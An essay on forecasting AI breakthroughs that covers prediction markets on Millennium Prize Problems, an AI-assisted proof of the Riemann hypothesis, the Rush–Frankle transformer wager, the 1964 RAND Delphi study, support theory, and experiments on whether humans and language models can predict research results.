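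The two Manifold markets of July 2025 had practically the same question. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* offered one option for 2025–2029, one for 2030–2049 and three for later or other outcomes. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only in capitalization, divided 2030–2050 into four options. Those years attracted 35% of the probability as a single option and 70% as four. People often give a possibility more weight when they see it in parts, which seems to be why 2025–2029 got 55% in the first market and only 31% in the second. Each market's forecast therefore seems to have reflected how its options were divided as well as what its traders believed.

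Traders' forecasts were incoherent in a simpler way in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, where they gave 65% to a solution before 2032 but only 63% to one before 2033. Their 13% for 2026 was also far too low, given that solving any one of the conjectures, which included the Riemann hypothesis, would have counted.

Manifold's traders did better with *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* in February 2026. They gave a solution a 25% chance, made up of 20% for a collaboration between humans and AI, 3% for AI alone and just under 2% for humans alone. Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, as the traders had thought most likely, although the market also required publication in a prestigious journal. With only 16 traders and very little play money at stake, the traders could easily have been lucky.

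Forecasters had underestimated AI's mathematical progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI models did so in July 2025, although *Hurtling through 2026* mentions that all of them failed the hardest problem. Earlier that month, an estimate listed on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) put gold for a publicly available model only months away, in January 2026. By then forecasters had three more years of evidence than the tournament's participants.

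### Wrong assumptions about the route

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet in March 2025 with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. As Litt explains in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he would lose if, by 2030, AI models could produce number theory papers on their own that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, Litt's expected gain was

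250 × (1 − p) − 750 × p = 250 − 1,000p

This is positive only when p is below 25%, so the bet made financial sense for Litt only if he thought success less likely than that. He conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later. AI had not yet met the terms, but OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten research problems, and he expected a good enough paper very soon.

Litt had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models turned out to be very good at a small part of what mathematicians do and still poor at much of the rest. Some abilities he thought they lacked were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths such as their vast knowledge.

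The bet described a breakthrough by its effect, so any way of producing a good enough paper would count. Litt seems to have estimated the chance of only one, in which AI first acquires a mathematician's full range of skills.

Some of LEAP's panellists made a similar assumption. Those with low forecasts often argued that solving a Millennium problem would require deep conceptual breakthroughs, which large language models could not produce. Several of them said that the field needed entirely new kinds of AI system, although Claude is a large language model.

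According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems for testing AI, nobody can tell which of the problems need new theory until people study the solutions. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. They may well have been right, since Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas. If so, the mistake was to expect that finding the connection would take decades.

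### Six weeks from the first idea to the proof

In August 2026 the Riemann hypothesis still looked out of reach. Anthropic's researchers had asked Claude to attempt it, but it soon gave up and turned to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from Claude's approaches to a proof, even on very optimistic assumptions.

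Maynard may have been right about those approaches, because the proof Alpöge describes starts from a different one. Mowshowitz's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November, 41 days later.

The starting point was related to a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in 1969 for a simpler cousin of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function that equals zero at every solution, and arranged for each of these zeros to count several times, just as x³ has a triple zero at x = 0. The number of times is called the multiplicity. If there are N solutions, each zero has multiplicity at least m, and the function can have at most d zeros in total, then

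N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

A higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions, as long as d doesn't grow too quickly. This method is much harder to apply to whole numbers, because the usual test for a repeated zero uses derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of its effect. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge says this is the step that would astonish other mathematicians.

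Before October, a forecaster could state the Riemann hypothesis but could not describe this argument. Even Alpöge, who chose the general direction, writes that Claude was far ahead near the end. A forecaster who relied on visible progress towards a proof would have given a probability close to zero in September, and would have had only six weeks to correct it.

The public had some warning, because OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to exclude them before. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already worked through the argument, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Metaculus' estimate moved in the right direction between July and November, from the 2040s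 to about 2035. But the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis had existed for four days when Alpöge announced it on 20 November, so people who looked at Metaculus that week were reading a forecast of something that had already happened.

### Forecasts that nobody had updated

Mowshowitz cautions that treating the 2035 estimate as a current forecast is slightly unfair, because many users don't update their predictions. He assumes that an updated estimate would have been somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

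Old forecasts can keep a median from moving. Suppose 33 of 65 forecasters gave dates after 2040 and never updated them. Even if the other 32 switched to 2026, the unweighted median would still be after 2040. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which reduces this effect but can't make up for a lack of recent forecasts.

Another question shows how slowly a small crowd can react. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, 14 forecasters gave a 39.3% chance that this would happen before 2030. The figure was 27.8% in July 2025, with 16 forecasters, and 26.5% in June 2026, with 17. Between the last two dates, AI models won olympiad gold and an OpenAI model settled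 a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, yet the median date moved only seven months earlier, from July 2036 to December 2035. The question's requirements justified some caution, since journals review papers slowly and the AI has to work alone, but they had applied from the start and don't explain why the successes made so little difference.

Williams reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who were asked a more recent question, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One event can't show that 10% was unreasonable, but together with the Metaculus and Manifold figures, the forecast suggests that outdated answers were only part of the problem.

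### What the question itself reveals

After the announcement, the forecaster Peter Wildeford shared an exchange in which Claude had estimated the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, given a certain level of effort. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude reviewed its errors, it said the largest was failing to consider why someone would ask. Mowshowitz describes the question as evidence that the proof might already exist.

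Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a proof before anyone asks is 0.05%, and people are r times as likely to ask that exact question if there is a proof as they are if there isn't. Then

P(proof | question) = 0.0005r / (0.0005r + 0.9995)

With r = 100 the answer is about 5%, and with r = 1,000 it is 33%. Choosing r is the difficult part. People have always asked about the Riemann hypothesis out of curiosity, so a general question about it is weak evidence. A question about a 40-day effort is much rarer, and 40 days is almost exactly the length of Alpöge's timeline.

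Low probabilities for short periods are usually right. On Metaculus, 75 people gave a 0.8% chance that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025, and none did. Claude's estimate might have been sensible for a random 40-day window, but the person asking had not picked the window at random.

Forecasting sites have a milder version of this problem. Their users write questions about events that are in the news or that someone thinks may be close, so the existence of a question can be evidence that a base rate does not include.

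### P versus NP

The Riemann proof also raises the question of how much forecasts for other open problems should change. Some people responded that the hypothesis must have been easier than expected, which would limit what the proof implies about AI. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts the point but replies that much more efficient AI methods may also be easier to find than expected. A single early proof can't show whether people overestimated the problem's difficulty or underestimated the AI. When AI solves several famous problems in a few months, though, it is less plausible that they all happened to be easy.

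P versus NP, another Millennium problem, was still open in early December 2026. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts believe they can't, which would mean P ≠ NP. In November 2025, the Metaculus users who forecast solution dates for all six problems put this one at September 2072.

On Kalshi, where people trade with real money, the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann announcement. A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1. If the Riemann proof were the only new evidence, it would justify that rise only if it were 19 times as likely when P versus NP will be resolved before 2028 as when it won't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks the market should have been above 5% beforehand. A trader who had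 started from 15% would have needed a factor of less than 6 to reach 50%. Some traders may also have been guessing at what AI companies had found in private. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out the new price, said he didn't trade partly because he lacked inside information.

The prices for different dates are hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution before 2027, then 37 days away, which Mowshowitz considers too high. They gave 50% before 2028, which implies that if the problem is still unresolved at the end of 2026, it has a (0.50 − 0.16) / 0.84 = 40% chance of being resolved in 2027. If the chance stayed at 40% in each later year, the probability of a resolution before 2030 would be about 82%. A trader might expect the yearly chance to drop, since each year without a resolution would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. Even allowing for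 that, Mowshowitz finds the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low to make sense.

Experts in the field disagree as well about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. In a blog post of 25 November 2026 on that week's AI results, Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

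The lack of a visible approach is weaker evidence that a proof is far off than it used to be, because the Riemann hypothesis seemed to lack one in August and had a proof by November. But Fortnow's side can cite proofs that several broad families of methods can't settle P versus NP, and the Riemann sceptics had no comparable argument. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay ruled out one family in 1975, and Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich ruled out another in 1994, on the assumption that certain kinds of secure cryptography exist. These theorems are a specific reason to expect a long search, although they don't limit how quickly AI might find a method outside those families.

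## Surveys and wagers on AI methods not yet found

People who forecast the next big method in AI first have to decide how to describe it, because what would count as one is much less clear than what would count as a proof of P ≠ NP. Two researchers working for RAND, an American research institute, had the same problem in 1963, when they asked experts to predict when scientific breakthroughs would happen, up to 50 years ahead.

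### Dating breakthroughs in 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 took part. The researchers formed six panels, including one on scientific breakthroughs, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. An average of 14.5 people per panel replied in each round. Between rounds, the researchers told the experts how opinion was divided and what reasons some dissenters gave, and the experts could then change their answers. In this procedure, called the Delphi method, the experts stay anonymous so that no one can win the argument by being the loudest person in a meeting, as Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method*.

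Gordon and Helmer acknowledged in their first questionnaire that forecasts based on current technology leave out sudden advances. They therefore started from what the world needed, on the premise that need leads to invention, and asked the panel to list breakthroughs that were "both urgently needed and feasible" within 50 years. As a result, the experts described most breakthroughs by their effects. "Controlled thermonuclear power", for example, doesn't specify how the reactor would work.

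The answers produced a list of 49 possible breakthroughs. In the next round, each expert divided the probability of each breakthrough among several periods, the last of which included "never". For each breakthrough, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of having happened, and took the median of those years. Later rounds reworded some items and dropped others, leaving 31.

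Wording seems to have affected the forecasts a great deal. The median date for widespread use of drugs that alter personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the researchers made the question more specific. The panel's membership also changed between rounds, so wording may not explain the whole shift.

The panel's median date for correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes was 2000, the year doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy. But the panel also expected fusion power by 1986, limited control of regional weather by 1990 and general immunization against bacteria and viruses by 1994. Gordon lists all three among the study's big misses. His list of successes is longer and includes organ transplants, desalination and automated translation. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND article, also finds that many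 of the predictions came true.

A stricter check gave a much worse result. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) assessed 61 of the study's forecasts, including some not about breakthroughs, and counted 11 successes, or 18%, although its table prints 16.4%. The success rate across all 16 documents it analyzed was about 35%.

The verdicts differ mainly because Gordon and Bauman counted a forecast as correct if the event had happened at all, whereas Mullins usually required it to happen close to the forecast date. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so fusion power, forecast 22 years ahead, had to arrive between about 1979 and 1993. Machine translation shows how much the timing requirement matters. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984 included automatic translating machines, but AI researchers surveyed in 2016 still thought machines were eight years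 from translating as well as an untrained bilingual person.

The experts also seem to have been too sure of their dates. Among those who gave a year by which they were 90% confident, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% year. With a constant hazard rate, it would be 3.3 times as far away, because the chance that something has not happened halves over each interval as long as the first, and takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 intervals to fall to 10%. For fusion, the 90% date would be about 2004 with a ratio of 1.8 and about 2037 with a constant hazard rate. The experts apparently thought of breakthroughs more as building projects with a completion date than as discoveries that might take several times longer than expected.

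Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their study could not uncover unanticipated breakthroughs. For instance, nothing on the panel's list resembles public-key encryption, which researchers invented in the 1970s. According to Time's *The Futurists*, other forecasters of the period also conceded that nobody could predict the timing or nature of basic breakthroughs such as nuclear fission.

### A bet on the transformer's successor

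In 2022 the computer scientists Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, and Jonathan Frankle, of Harvard and the AI company MosaicML, bet on whether something would displace the transformer. Rush bet that it would, although neither of them could describe the breakthrough this would take.

Frankle wins the wager described in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position" on 1 January 2027 in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". These tasks are standard tests of how well computers handle human language.

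That October, in *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) asked Rush about the bet. Rush had become interested in S4, a state space model. Such a model keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each word, as a recurrent network does, but its linear update rule allows parallel training. Rush's bet covered any sufficiently different design, not only S4, so his chance of winning was at least as high as the chance that S4 or a descendant would take the lead.

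Even so, Rush expected to lose. For a talk, he had looked for important changes to the transformer since 2017 and found none in its core. He also thought that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead and can't risk an unfamiliar design. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He called the wager partly a bet on "the sociology of science".

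For Rush to win, somebody must therefore find a better design and somebody must also use it at full scale in time:

P(Rush wins) = P(better design found) × P(it takes the lead by 2027, given that it is found)

Someone who assigns these factors probabilities of 60% and 20% should give Rush only a 12% chance of winning, even though they think a better design will probably be found. A win for Frankle would therefore be weak evidence that no better design exists.

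Knowing exactly how a design works isn't enough to predict how important it will become either. Rush wrote a well-known line-by-line guide to the transformer's code and saw at once that the transformer was useful for translation. But he told Potts that he couldn't have foreseen its importance in the rest of machine learning.

### The odds over time

In May 2024, the Metaculus users will_aldred and elifland asked the site's forecasters about nearly the same proposition. The table shows the forecasters' estimates alongside prices from the Manifold market on the wager itself.

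| Date | Source | Participants | Chance that Frankle's side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | will_aldred and elifland | 13 | 72% |
| Between October 2024 and autumn 2025 | Metaculus | 16 | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 126 | 56% |
| Autumn 2025 | Metaculus | 19 | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 129 | 64% |

Part of the rise on Metaculus is to be expected as a deadline approaches. Laplace's rule also produces a rise, without using any evidence about AI research. If the transformer has lasted n years without being displaced, the rule gives it a chance of (n + 1) / (n + k + 1) of lasting k more. Counting from 2017, that is 60% at the end of 2022, 80% at the end of 2024 and 90% at the end of 2025. The Metaculus estimate went from slightly below these figures to above them, but there were so few forecasters that three or four newcomers could have moved it considerably.

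The gap between the two sites is harder to explain. In the second half of 2025, one crowd gave Frankle's side a 98% chance of winning and the other gave it 56%. Manifold's traders have little reason to correct a bad price because they bet only play money, and some of them were unsure what "Transformer-like" meant.

### What counts as "Transformer-like"?

One trader asked about Jamba, a language model from AI21 Labs. Only one in eight of Jamba's layers uses attention, and the others use Mamba, a descendant of S4. If a model like this led the benchmarks, both Frankle and Rush could claim to have won, Frankle because it uses attention and Rush because most of its layers don't.

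Uncertainty about hybrids can account for a wide range of prices. Suppose a trader gives 35% to an ordinary transformer leading on the day, 60% to a hybrid and 5% to a design without attention. Frankle's chance is then

0.35 + 0.60 × P(hybrids count as Transformer-like)

The trader's probability is 95% if they are sure hybrids count, 35% if they are sure hybrids don't, and 65% if they have no idea. Traders with identical expectations about AI could therefore disagree by 60 percentage points.

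The mathematics makes the boundary even less clear. Consider a recurrent network whose memory is a table of numbers, M. At each word t, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as a transformer does, then updates the memory and reads from it:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Mₜqₜ

Starting from an empty memory, Mₜ is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ for every word i up to t. The output is therefore

outputₜ = Σ (kᵢ · qₜ) vᵢ, summed over all words i up to t

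This is attention without the softmax, and researchers call it linear attention. The calculation is a recurrent network in the first form and a kind of attention in the second. Many state space models are closely related to it.

People have tried to settle such cases with definitions. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if it combines information from different parts of the input mostly through attention, including linear attention. By that standard, Jamba probably isn't a transformer, but the recurrent network above is. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* instead lists the components that a transformer-like model must have. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the creator promised to resolve in the transformer's favour if the result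 was too close to call, but traders still had to ask whether Mamba was a transformer.

According to a trader who asked him, Rush decided that a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks, counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. He was less sure about diffusion models, which refine random noise in steps and often contain transformer blocks. He told Potts that he would have to discuss them with Frankle.

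The successors don't have an agreed name either. Latent Space (2024) found several terms in use, including "subquadratic attention", but some of the designs had no connection with attention, so the organizers of its review chose "post-transformers" as a name for the catch-all category. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) compared the speed, memory use and benchmark scores of many alternatives to judge when and where *pure* attention-based transformers might be surpassed. A hybrid could surpass them without Rush winning the bet.

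In early December 2026, the wager has less than four weeks to run, and Metaculus plans to resolve its question on 2 January. The forecasts favour Frankle, and the main doubt seems to be how to classify the leading models, whose makers often publish little about their designs. For example, OpenAI called GPT-4 "Transformer-style" in its 2023 technical report and gave no further details of the architecture.

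The wager also covers only breakthroughs in architecture. A Manifold trader stopped betting on Rush's side after deciding that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. This training has greatly improved models' reasoning since 2024, but it can't help Rush win because it doesn't replace the transformer.

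### Does advanced AI need a new idea?

The large surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when machines will reach some level of ability, not what methods they will use. Grace and others surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The dates alone don't show whether respondents expected existing methods to improve faster or new ones to arrive sooner.

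The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods more directly for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The result shows widespread doubt but is hard to turn into a forecast, because one person may use "unlikely" to mean 10% and another to mean 35%. "Current approaches" is also vague, since respondents could count reinforcement learning for reasoning as a current approach or as a new idea.

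Believing that AGI needs new ideas doesn't commit anyone to a late date. If s is the chance that present methods suffice, then

P(AGI by T) = s × P(AGI by T, given that they suffice) + (1 − s) × P(AGI by T, given that they don't)

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave two of these numbers in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought it was about 50–50 whether AGI needed new ideas, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If he put the chance by 2030 at 80% assuming present methods suffice, then to be coherent he would have to put it at 20% assuming new ideas are needed. The 20% is a probability for breakthroughs that nobody had made, and people who give a date for AGI usually don't state it.

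Sutskever thinks the field needs fundamental research again, but he still expected AI that learns as well as people do within 5 to 20 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more trust in present methods. He has long argued that computing power, data and a few other basic ingredients matter more than clever techniques. In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, a period that overlaps with Sutskever's range.

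Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects a new architecture. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students that it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (a type of recurrent network). Altman describes the breakthrough only by its effect, and the size of that effect could depend on the scale of training, as the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks does.

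Dubach argues that the transformer's worst weaknesses are built into its design. Standard attention compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Feyza Duman Keles and others proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no method of computing attention exactly can avoid this kind of growth. Their proof is a good reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't show that a design that needs less computation could do the job as well.

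### Forecasts that named the method

Some forecasters have named the methods they expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company using two new methods by March 2027. The first is "neuralese recurrence and memory". Today's reasoning models mostly think at length by writing words and reading them back. A model using neuralese would instead feed its internal lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words, back into its earlier layers. The second is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers give a model extra time or many copies of itself to produce better answers, train a new model to give those answers quickly, and repeat.

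Kokotajlo and his co-authors could describe these methods because other people had already proposed them. Researchers at Meta had built a small version of the first in 2024, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described the second several years earlier. The co-authors were therefore forecasting whether known ideas would work well enough at large scale for a leading company to adopt them. One obvious reason to doubt neuralese was that it brings back the step-by-step processing that the transformer had removed from training. They expected the benefits to outweigh this drawback by April 2027, but added that something else might play the same role if they didn't. Allowing for a substitute makes the forecast more likely to be right but harder to score. April 2027 has not arrived yet, and when it does, outsiders may not be able to tell what a company is using.

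Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed a different method, in which AI learns by predicting abstract summaries of what it will observe, not every detail. In 2025 Meta used this method to train a model on video that could plan simple movements for a robot arm. This is evidence that the method works for at least one task, but it doesn't show whether language models can reach human-level intelligence.

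The S4 design that attracted Rush has also had mixed results. It led to Mamba and then to hybrids such as Jamba, a considerable success for a design from a small academic group. But Jamba uses Mamba alongside attention, so anyone who predicted in 2022 that S4's descendants would replace attention would have been wrong in Jamba's case.

Successful guesses are easier to remember than failed ones, so these examples can't show how often such forecasts succeed. Suppose 200 researchers each name a different approach, and each has an independent 2% chance of leading to a major advance. About four will be right on average, and the chance that at least one is right is

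1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Afterwards, the successful researchers will seem to have had foresight, even if everyone was guessing. In an October 2016 paper, Kaiser and Bengio reported experiments that favoured a convolutional memory over attention for translation. Had convolutional networks won, people might now cite that paper as evidence of foresight. To test whether anyone can pick winning methods, researchers would need all 200 guesses, recorded before the results were known. Gordon and Helmer kept such a list for their panel, so fusion power and weather control are still on record alongside gene therapy.

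## Experiments on judging breakthroughs and research ideas

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the questions in advance and keep every answer, so the results include the failures as well as the lucky guesses. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people's probabilities add up. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether people and language models can tell which research ideas will work.

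### When the parts add up to more than the whole

A coherent forecaster gives an event the same probability however it is described. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people often don't, and proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58% on average. The average estimates for specific causes were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

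According to support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Someone who weighs A against B gives A the probability

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting A into parts A₁ and A₂ reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, or makes it more prominent, so

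s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose someone asks a forecaster whether any new method will cut the cost of training AI tenfold by 2030. "Some method" has a support of 3 and "no method" has 7. The questioner then replaces "some method" with five named methods and "any other", each with a support of 1. Finally, the forecaster judges separately the chance that each of these six will be the first to succeed. The alternative to each is now "anything else, including no method". Its parts would have a total support of 12, but it has only 9 because the description is vague.

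| Question | Calculation | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will some method succeed? | 3 / (3 + 7) | 30% |
| Will one of these five, or any other, succeed? | 6 / (6 + 7) | 46% |
| Will this one be first? (six separate questions) | 6 × 1 / (1 + 9) | 60% |

A coherent forecaster would give the same total each time. The questions must ask which method will succeed *first*, because otherwise several could succeed, and even a coherent forecaster's probabilities for the methods could add up to more than the probability that at least one succeeds. For example, if five independent methods each have a 10% chance, those chances add up to 50%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

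The theory also predicts that describing the alternative in detail lowers the forecast. If the questioner listed reasons why no method might succeed and this doubled the support for "no method" to 14, the 46% in the table would fall back to 30%. The two Manifold markets on the Millennium problems fit the theory, since traders gave the same years more weight when a market split them into more options.

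Tversky and Koehler tested whether people judge a listed possibility to be more likely because they take the listing as a hint. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of the participant's own phone number. That digit couldn't be taken as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. A forecaster might therefore do better answering "Out of 100 problems like this, how many will somebody solve by 2030?"

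An earlier experiment found that people underestimate the possibilities a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including "all other problems". When they removed several major causes from the diagram, people gave "all other problems" a 14% share, although answers to the full version implied that it should have risen to about 47%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake, even though they knew the missing causes. Forecasters who list possible breakthroughs have even more reason to worry about the probability they leave for everything else, because nobody can give them a complete list to check it against.

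Later experiments have supported the theory in some cases but not in others. When 32 men experienced in planning searches judged a fictional missing-person case, those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person had left. But in 1999 Constantinos Hadjichristidis and others found the opposite effect when they listed only unlikely examples. Students thought "death from a natural cause" was more probable than a longer description that named a few rare causes and then included all the others. The same year, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that people's probabilities for two exhaustive alternatives could add up to less than 100%, which the formula above doesn't allow. This happened when people knew very little about either alternative, for example when they judged which of two liquids has the higher freezing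 point.

The effect of naming breakthroughs therefore probably depends on which ones the questioner names. Naming five plausible methods should raise the total, while naming five far-fetched ones might lower it. None of these experiments involved inventions, so the size of the effect on forecasts of breakthroughs is unknown.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Once someone has written an idea down, forecasters can predict whether it will work rather than whether anyone will find it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well people and models make this kind of prediction. They collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's tests. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so that differences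 in test conditions would not affect the comparison.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing.

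Human experts did no better than guessing either. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right about 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained model. Counting only the answers of the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, would have raised the experts' total to just 27. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. Results on the full test set are strong evidence that the model beats guessing, but the evidence that it beats the experts is a difference of only seven pairs.

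The experts' votes agreed with the majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence that they shared a sense of what works, because five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The chance rate is above 50% because each person's vote helps to decide the majority.

This matters for tests that use experts' opinions as the right answers. Anthropic's TASTE, for example, consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Other researchers agree with these answers about 77% of the time, and the best model 60%. The test measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, and those could be a poor guide to which proposal would succeed.

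Published ideas have already passed some selection, so Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model can judge completely new ideas.

Two studies suggest that training and past results matter more than a model's general ability when judging research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for this task matched or beat leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) asked models to rank possible changes to AI systems, using records of more than 2,600 experiments. Giving the models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted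 and actual rankings by 0.27, and could help more than switching to another model.

### Predicting results in neuroscience

In neuroscience, models have a larger lead over experts, but on an easier task. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test that pairs each of 200 summaries of studies published in 2023 with a version altered to give a different result, for instance by changing "increases" to "decreases". The 171 neuroscientists who took the test picked the real version 63.4% of the time, while language models averaged 81.4%.

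The models didn't have to explain a choice or even state one. The researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier words)]

Here t is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one given the preceding text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, so their choices also depended on the background and methods.

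Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench much easier than their own task, because the correct answer is a text that contains the actual result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that success depends on picking up patterns in scientific writing and doesn't require reasoning like a scientist's.

Luo and colleagues call both the models and the experts calibrated because their more confident choices were more often right. This is weaker than calibration in the usual sense. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time when saying 90%, and 60% of the time when saying 70%, would also qualify. The models' confidence was measured as the difference between two perplexities, so the study produced no model probabilities to check.

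The researchers also warn that scientists could miss breakthroughs if they ran only the experiments a model predicted would succeed. A result that a model confidently predicts may be only a small advance, while a finding that contradicts the prediction might lead to a major one.

In all these tests, someone else supplies the possibilities. A judge could get every pair right without ever coming up with an idea, and might still be unable to estimate how likely anyone else was to come up with one.

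### Choosing the next experiment

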